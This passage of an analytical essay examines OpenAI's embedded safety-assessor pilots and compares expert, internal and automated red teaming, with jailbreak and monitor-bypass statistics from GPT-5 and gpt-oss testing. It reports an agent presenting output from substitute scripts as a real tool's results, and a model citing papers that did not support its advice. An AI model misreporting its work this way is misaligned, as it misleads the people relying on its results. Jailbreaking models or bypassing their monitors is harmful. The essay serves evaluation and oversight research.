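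Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is a problem for all embedded work, because outsiders can't repeat a study of records they aren't allowed to see.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's description of their access in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critique in his newsletter. Depending on the assessment, the outside assessors may see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents. They may also talk to some of the staff responsible for the work. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

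Apollo's pilot involves six people for four months. If they all work full time, that comes to about 4,000 hours, as much as 800 members of the Red Teaming Network would contribute at five hours each. Apollo planned to examine four claims by OpenAI:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert safety measures
- strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
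- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to a shorter, six-week pilot starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce staff work on site and review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly. They get access to a handful of models with raw reasoning traces, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read selected evaluations, many transcripts and the documents behind safety cases.

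OpenAI intends to let METR look for misaligned behaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR would set its own priorities and could sample checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did and see what OpenAI's monitors had flagged. The two organisations also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of the monitors.

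Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and their main audience is OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is right that it is closer to consulting than to assessment. That doesn't make it less useful for safety, but OpenAI shouldn't count it as independent scrutiny in the same way as the other three. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, although assessors don't ordinarily assess a company that might buy them.

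### Talking to employees

Assessors learn a lot from conversation, because documents contain only what somebody thought worth writing down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

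Under Apollo's rules, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees the assessors can speak to. If anyone else contacts the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

If an engineer on the list mentions over lunch that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for three days in October, Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI, called an attestation, or independent proof, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to provide the attestation, Apollo can say so in its report and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

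An attestation rule has merit, since the engineer may have misunderstood what happened, and a published rumour would harm both organisations. The list of approved employees is harder to defend. An employee who isn't on it but wants to report a problem knows that OpenAI will learn she has contacted the assessors before she can tell them anything important. Three of her colleagues had recently lost their jobs in a dispute about sharing information, so she may well keep quiet. OpenAI could let assessors hear her first and apply the attestation rule afterwards, which would still keep unverified claims out of the report.

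### Redactions and unreleased models

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of the agreement. Apollo plans two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

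Transluce has editorial control over its report and can likewise say if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. This disclosure term is one of the best in any of the agreements because it gives OpenAI a reason to consider refusals carefully and lets readers judge them.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a large exception for a programme concerned with training and internal use. If the most troubling behaviour appears in an internal model, the public report will have to leave it out. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to it. But outsiders can't check whether the committee acts on problems that were left out of the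 public report.

### One part of one model's training

Problems with the Apollo arrangement emerged within three weeks. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

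Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. He also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

Because the access is described as "initial", OpenAI could still widen it later. But even for the first stage, the November announcement had promised selected models and checkpoints, in the plural, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could examine only a fraction of the claim about training incentives and would have almost no evidence for judging whether models had misbehaved during internal use. Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit.

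### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have real employee-level access and aren't there to do a specific job. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but concluded that the pilots didn't meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention what Altman had said in September.

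The critics are right if "employee-level" and "employee-like" access are taken literally. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to either. Employees can usually speak to colleagues without permission and read their messages.

OpenAI has fair reasons for starting with a six-week pilot, but they don't fully justify it, because Altman had not promised a pilot. The company told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A pilot can also reveal security or scheduling problems before dozens of outsiders arrive, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

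### Staying independent inside the building

Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace and equipment. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's staff, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds, but a lab could also use this power to keep out a critic.

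The cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols would be most useful if they stopped assessors from moving straight to a job at OpenAI or to a rival with what they had learned.

Transluce plans to describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also can't deal with the influence of future access, since an evaluator may fear that a lab will cut off its access after a harsh report.

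The planned follow-up in 2027 puts Transluce in this position, because OpenAI will decide on broader access after seeing the results of the pilot. Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI while still negotiating over access, which is some evidence that an assessor can resist such pressure. An organisation with less money or a weaker reputation might not have taken the risk.

Long stays also make the problem of familiarity worse. Assessors who share an office with a lab's researchers for months will come to like some of them and may start to see the lab's habits as normal. Anthropic compares its scheme to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks. Bank regulators commonly rotate those examiners so that they don't grow too close to the bank. AI labs could ask their partners to rotate half of each team every six months, so that it always includes people who remember the last model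 and people who are new to the company.

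## What outside experts add to internal and automated testing

Outside experts do only part of a lab's testing, even when they spend months in its offices. The lab's own staff also test every model, and software can send more prompts in a day than a person could type in a year. Outside experts justify their cost if they find problems that staff and software miss, or judge problems more accurately.

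### The division of work

Internal testers know the model best. When SecureBio tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025, the product seemed to change partway through. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* system card, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. It scored lower than the older o3 model on the questions SecureBio was asking at the time. An OpenAI engineer could probably have found out quickly what had changed, but SecureBio could only report what it saw. Staff can also start testing earlier and examine secret safeguards.

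Outside experts know their fields, which can help them recognise false results. When SecureBio asked an AI agent to use a protein-design tool, the agent couldn't install or run it, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. A tester who had never used such a tool could easily have accepted them. Outside experts also have careers elsewhere, so they usually have little to lose if a launch is delayed.

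Automated testing can produce far more test conversations than people can by hand. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that more than 70 of Microsoft's security and safety experts attacked the model manually, while Microsoft's software scaled the tests up to almost a million adversarial conversations. At three minutes per conversation, one person would need about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work, to complete a million.

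These strengths complement each other. Suppose a lab's staff notice that a new model gives much more detailed medical answers than the last one. They ask a hospital pharmacist to test it, and she finds that it confuses milligrams with millilitres in Portuguese, an error the automated tests would not have targeted. Software then tries 5,000 versions of her question in 40 languages, including some, such as Hungarian, that she might never have tried. She checks a sample of the answers because the automated grader may miss a dangerous dose.

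### How scope limits what outsiders find

The lab's instructions largely determine which problems outsiders can discover. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack the model. Its automated attacks targeted only the model, but it also asked two outside groups to spend two weeks testing the wider system, including the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. The groups reported 47 findings, which were narrowed to ten notable issues, and OpenAI changed its safeguards and connectors before release. If OpenAI had asked the groups to test only the model, they would probably have missed most of these issues.

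*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that many current approaches concentrate on the model and neglect the products built around it. Focusing on the model can still be sensible when the lab mainly wants comparable results.

Giving testers complete freedom doesn't guarantee wide coverage. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a more structured way to red team language models, points out that testers with open-ended instructions may drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. Their attacks also reflect their own experience. A lab could assign each expert a specific area for most of her time and leave the last hour for exploring anything she found odd.

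### People against software

Studies that compare people with automated attacks have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they set different tasks.

Human red teamers did much better than automated attacks in a 2024 study of models with added defences against jailbreaks. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reproduces a review of the study that gives its main results. Against one defence, people succeeded 51.7% of the time, and a combination of automated attacks 8.3%. For two other defences, the figures were 75.4% versus 10.0% and 87.9% versus 68.3%. People were also better at recovering biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model.

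The comparison tested human and automated attackers on the same benchmark of harmful requests and against the same defences. The humans did better because of jailbreaking tactics, such as role-play and building up a request over several turns, so the result does not show that subject knowledge helps. Automated attackers have improved a great deal since 2024, and the gap may now be much smaller or even reversed.

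*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges from an online training platform. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Everyone faced the same challenges, but users chose whether to automate, and only 5.2% did. Those users were probably more skilled than average, so some of the advantage may come from their skill rather than from automation.

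*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison, but between attack ideas instead of testers. It ran one automated system against Llama 3.1 70B with different libraries of attacks. The system succeeded 75% of the time with attacks devised by people and 78% with attacks proposed by an AI agent. With both libraries, it succeeded 82% of the time according to the paper's table, or 86% according to its text. The AI's ideas were about as good as the published human ones, and combining them helped.

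These results don't show which method is better in general. As *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains, human attackers range from beginners to experts, and a human attempt costs far more than an automated one. More importantly for this subject, none of these studies compares domain experts with lay people. A skilled jailbreaker and a virologist are both "human red teamers" in such studies, but a lab hires them for different reasons.

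### Four groups and one model

The tests of GPT-5's biological safeguards come closer to showing what different kinds of outsiders contribute, because several groups attacked them in the summer of 2025 and OpenAI reported each group's results separately.

| Testers | Effort | What they found | How serious it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 people with PhDs in biological fields | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 potential jailbreaks | Three gave specific information of practical use, which OpenAI's monitor would have blocked |
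| Red teamers on Gray Swan's online platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, which fell into six groups | In a sample of 60, the monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two were grading errors |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities and one possible bypass of the monitor | The bypass made the answers much worse |
| UK AISI | Not given | Several jailbreaks of the model | One got past every layer of protection |

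The monitor is a separate model that checks GPT-5's answers for dangerous biology before the user sees them. Only UK AISI is reported to have got past every layer without a loss of quality. It had the unusually deep access described earlier, so skill alone may not explain its success.

In the Gray Swan result, 277 reports contained only six kinds of jailbreak, which shows how repetitive large numbers of attacks can be. The biologists took about eight hours per report, or 127 hours for each of the three that OpenAI considered practically useful. Finding only three is evidence that useful answers were hard to get.

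About half of the 19 biologists had substantial experience of red teaming OpenAI's earlier models, and OpenAI chose the rest for their background in computational biology. It didn't report the two groups' findings separately, which could have shown whether experience with jailbreaks or specialist knowledge mattered more. The groups also shared discoveries in a Slack channel, which probably made the campaign more productive but would have blurred the comparison.

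OpenAI ran a better-controlled test with 25 people from defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. They tried to get help with planning violent attacks and saw answers from GPT-5 and o3 side by side, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5 safer 65.1% of the time. With this design, neither the choice of question nor loyalty to the newer model can easily explain the result. The test only compared the two models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 was safe enough.

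### Clinicians and medical answers

Field knowledge is valuable in medicine because many wrong answers sound correct. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together a group of 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals, who wrote prompts based on realistic clinical work, such as summarising a patient's notes or suggesting a treatment.

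The researchers ran 376 prompts on four versions of ChatGPT, and six medically trained reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 answers inappropriate, or 20.1%. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.5% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o. These models are long out of date, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the kinds of error are still worth studying.

Someone without medical training could spot some of the errors. When asked for the due date of a patient whose last period began on 1 September, GPT-3.5 wrote that it should add 280 days but gave the date as 30 November.

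Other errors were much harder to notice. GPT-4 with internet access said that a woman with chest pain could not be having a particular type of heart attack, because a heart tracing didn't show the usual sign. A reviewer explained that the sign can appear on a later tracing. Most lay testers would have accepted the model's answer, which was confident and gave a reason. In another case, GPT-4 cited three real papers for its advice on chronic pain and named them correctly, but none of them supported the advice.

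The researchers gave every version the same prompts to control for differences in wording and content. In 81 cases, GPT-3.5 answered appropriately but at least one newer version didn't. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since each version answered each prompt only once. In some prompts, the researchers changed only the patient's race, gender or name. The advice for White patients then stressed empathy, while the advice for Black patients focused on keeping records in case of legal action.

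The study reports the mixed teams' results together, so it doesn't show how much the clinicians added. A useful follow-up would give the same model and the same number of hours to a team of clinicians, a team of lay people and an automated system. Clinicians who didn't know the source of each prompt could then judge all the answers. Without such a trial I can only guess, but the heart attack example suggests that clinicians would add more by recognising errors than by provoking them.

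### How biologists rated the help for novices

Experts who probe a model can make judgements that software can't easily make. Seven panellists with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours probing the helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent.

On average, the experts rated the agent's success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. It came close to an expert's level on questions about protocols and troubleshooting, but did worse on tasks that required it to act, such as using design software. The experts thought it would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because these people already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. The agent also made mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

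These ratings come from 21 to 35 hours of work in total, with no control group. The experts had to imagine what a novice would do with an answer, which is difficult for someone who knows the subject well. They may overestimate how much an answer helps because they fill in missing steps without noticing, or underestimate it because they forget how much a beginner gains from a simple explanation.

OpenAI tested novices directly in the quiz study described earlier. On questions about abrin, a plant poison, people averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT Agent and 44.7% without any AI model. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9% with ChatGPT Agent and 37.8% without any AI model. Both groups could use search engines and had the same time limit. The study had enough participants to detect only a large effect.

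The quiz results are compatible with the experts' findings. The quiz involved the product with its safeguards on, whereas the experts used a helpful-only model, so the small difference may reflect the model's refusals more than gaps in its knowledge.

OpenAI has said that the GPT-5 system card includes expert probing of that model too, but the card's chapters on outside testing and biological risk don't separately rate how much GPT-5 would help a novice. They do report SecureBio's finding that the helpful-only version of GPT-5 was broadly similar in capability to the helpful-only version of o3.

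Two later studies give some idea of how accurate the experts' judgments were. In a study by Scale Labs, SecureBio and university researchers, novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several biosecurity benchmarks. Overall, the novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet, though all the tasks were done on a computer.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. Models from mid-2025 didn't substantially increase the number who completed complex procedures, though there were signs of a modest benefit.

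Together, these results fit the experts' view that the models had plenty of knowledge but practical skill was still an obstacle. Seven people reached that view in a few hours each, while the trial took two months in a laboratory. Expert probing therefore gives good early warning, but a lab shouldn't treat the experts' estimate as a measurement, especially for newer models that may be better at guiding someone through physical work.

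### When to check the method

Outside experts can sometimes help without using a model. The best example is OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a downloadable model that it retrained for harmful uses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing. They first rewarded the model for obeying harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it to search the web and answer biology questions, and trained another version on hacking challenges.

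On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold for biological risk, so these results supported releasing gpt-oss.

An outside group that repeated this expensive experiment would probably have got similar numbers. The more important doubts were about its design, because a real attacker might find a better way to train the model, or the tests might not measure what an attacker needs. Experts could look for both problems by reading the material OpenAI shared.

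METR noticed how much depended on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which the older o3 had not already beaten experts. METR asked for more checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran every model and added training examples in which o3 had inserted errors into procedures.

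The three reviewers (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations. In the gpt-oss system card, OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent, and gives reasons for rejecting the other three urgent ones. One of those three was to remove ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it reflected real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test provided the same information, which seems like the right decision.

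OpenAI wanted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would help draw out or measure dangerous capabilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up, could make the model more dangerous. METR also urged OpenAI to state clear criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. The reviewers could therefore improve the measurement, but they did not know exactly what result would have stopped the release.

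Reviewing a method makes most sense when an experiment is very expensive and the main worry is that it was badly designed. If the lab may have run the tests carelessly or reported them selectively, outsiders need to run at least some of them. SecureBio did this for gpt-oss by testing the retrained model on four of its own biology benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues report that the model scored about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. This was a good compromise because OpenAI paid for the expensive training and an outside group measured the result.

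### Estimating what everyone missed

A lab that uses several groups of testers can estimate how many failures remain by comparing what each group found. Suppose internal testers find 40 distinct failures in a model, outsiders find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Together, they have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct failures.

The outsiders found 12 of the 40 failures that the staff had found, or 30%. If they were just as good at finding the rest, their list should contain 30% of all the failures in the model. A list of 30 then implies a total of 100:

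40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Subtracting the 58 known failures leaves 42 that nobody has seen. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. A common correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 41 × 31 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 97 failures in total.

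Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. It later spread to related problems. For example, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to actions by AI agents that are missing from a company's records.

The simple calculation assumes that the two groups work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Shared blind spots break both assumptions. If the model had 50 more failures that appeared only in Tagalog, and nobody in either group wrote Tagalog, the two lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 100. The true total would be 150, with 92 failures unseen instead of 42.

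Failures that are easy to find cause a similar error, because both groups tend to notice them. This increases the overlap and makes the testing look more complete than it is. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions and that the estimates come out too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. The example has only two groups. More elaborate versions allow for faults that differ in difficulty and testers who differ in skill, as *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) explains, but they can't reveal a failure that no tester can find.

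The opposite error occurs when the lab sensibly sends outsiders to areas its staff haven't tested, because the lists then hardly overlap. With three shared failures instead of 12, the estimate rises to 400, even if the model hasn't changed. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same effect in counting citations. Authors usually cite a result by either its label or its name, so searches for the two overlap too little and the estimated total is too high.

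To get a useful estimate, a lab would have to set aside one area, have at least four teams test it without sharing findings, and decide beforehand when two reports describe the same failure. The last step matters a lot because Gray Swan's 277 reports would give a very different estimate from the six groups of jailbreaks they contained. OpenAI had several teams attack GPT-5's biological safeguards, but its system card doesn't state how many found the same jailbreaks. Publishing that overlap would reveal nothing about how the attacks worked. I would treat the result as a rough minimum, and as a reason to keep testing if it were high.

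### Judging a model that knows more than the expert

Ahmad and colleagues warned in 2024 that people would need more and more knowledge to judge models. A year later, models outperformed most specialists in parts of biology. SecureBio gave GPT-5 and human experts questions about practical laboratory problems, matching each expert's questions to their background.

| Test | GPT-5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
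| Virology | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Work with human pathogens | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 32.4% |

Models have since improved further. In a later assessment, SecureBio found that an unreleased model outscored every other model it had tested on the virology questions.

An expert with a lower score can still be a good judge, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. The housing lawyer may not remember every decision on eviction, but she can look up the four that the model cites. A biologist can check whether a named tool really produced a result. This works best when the answer includes something to check, such as a source, a calculation or a program that runs.

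Expert review works less well for advice about physical work. If a model recommends an unusual temperature for growing cells, it may be wrong, or it may have combined three obscure papers that the biologist reviewing it has never read. Testing the advice could take her weeks in the laboratory. If she instead rates it as useless because it differs from her own practice, she could make a dangerous model look safe.

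Test results are mixed. In August 2025, every model OpenAI reported on scored below the median expert's 42% at fixing errors in published laboratory procedures. Those models are more than a year old, so it would be unwise to rely on the gap. But the result shows why a lab should ask which specific tasks an expert can judge, rather than whether experts can judge biology in general. A virologist may be a poor judge of the model's general knowledge but an excellent judge of the one procedure she performs every week.

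Labs can adapt by giving experts narrower questions. A lab could give each step of a plan to someone who has done that step, instead of asking one biologist to rate the whole plan. It could also ask experts to choose between two answers, as OpenAI did with the security professionals, or let them use another AI model to find sources. The last option needs care because two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and the expert would then be doubting an answer that both models gave confidently.

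### Will automation replace most human testing?

Automated attackers cost little per attempt, don't get tired and don't suffer from reading disturbing material. In early 2025, AI models already proposed attacks about as effective as human ones, and they have become much more capable since. Labs could also use each new model to test the next one. When the aim is to find a wording that gets past a known safeguard, people probably won't need to do most of the work for much longer.

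The main argument for using outside experts alongside automated testing is that somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a model that can attack other models in pursuit of any goal written in ordinary language, including goals it wasn't trained on. The developers used automated graders to judge success. They acknowledge that human evaluation would have been better, but say that judging whether answers were really harmful would take specialised expertise for the unfamiliar goals. They also didn't train or test the model specifically for attacks in languages other than English.

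*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives people a smaller role. Software generates the attacks and reports the failures, and experts audit a sample of the reports to estimate how many are false alarms. This uses their time efficiently, but it can't catch failures the software wrongly accepted as safe. To find those, the lab would also need to give experts a sample of the answers the software judged safe.

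Someone must also choose the goals. An automated attacker told to look for dangerous medical advice might find thousands of examples without testing whether the model treats Black and White patients differently. A capable model could propose that test, and future models will probably suggest many good ideas that experts overlook. But a model's suggestions come from what people have already written down, and a pharmacist may have seen a parent make a new mistake that morning.

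Better software also can't make a lab's tests independent of the lab. If OpenAI writes the automated attacker, the grader and the rules, all three can contain the same error about what is safe. An outside organisation can avoid some of this by running its own automated attacks, as Gray Swan did when it tested GPT-5 for prompt injection. Human testers may therefore make only a tiny share of all the attempts on a model, while outside experts still make many of the decisions about what to test and which answers are dangerous.
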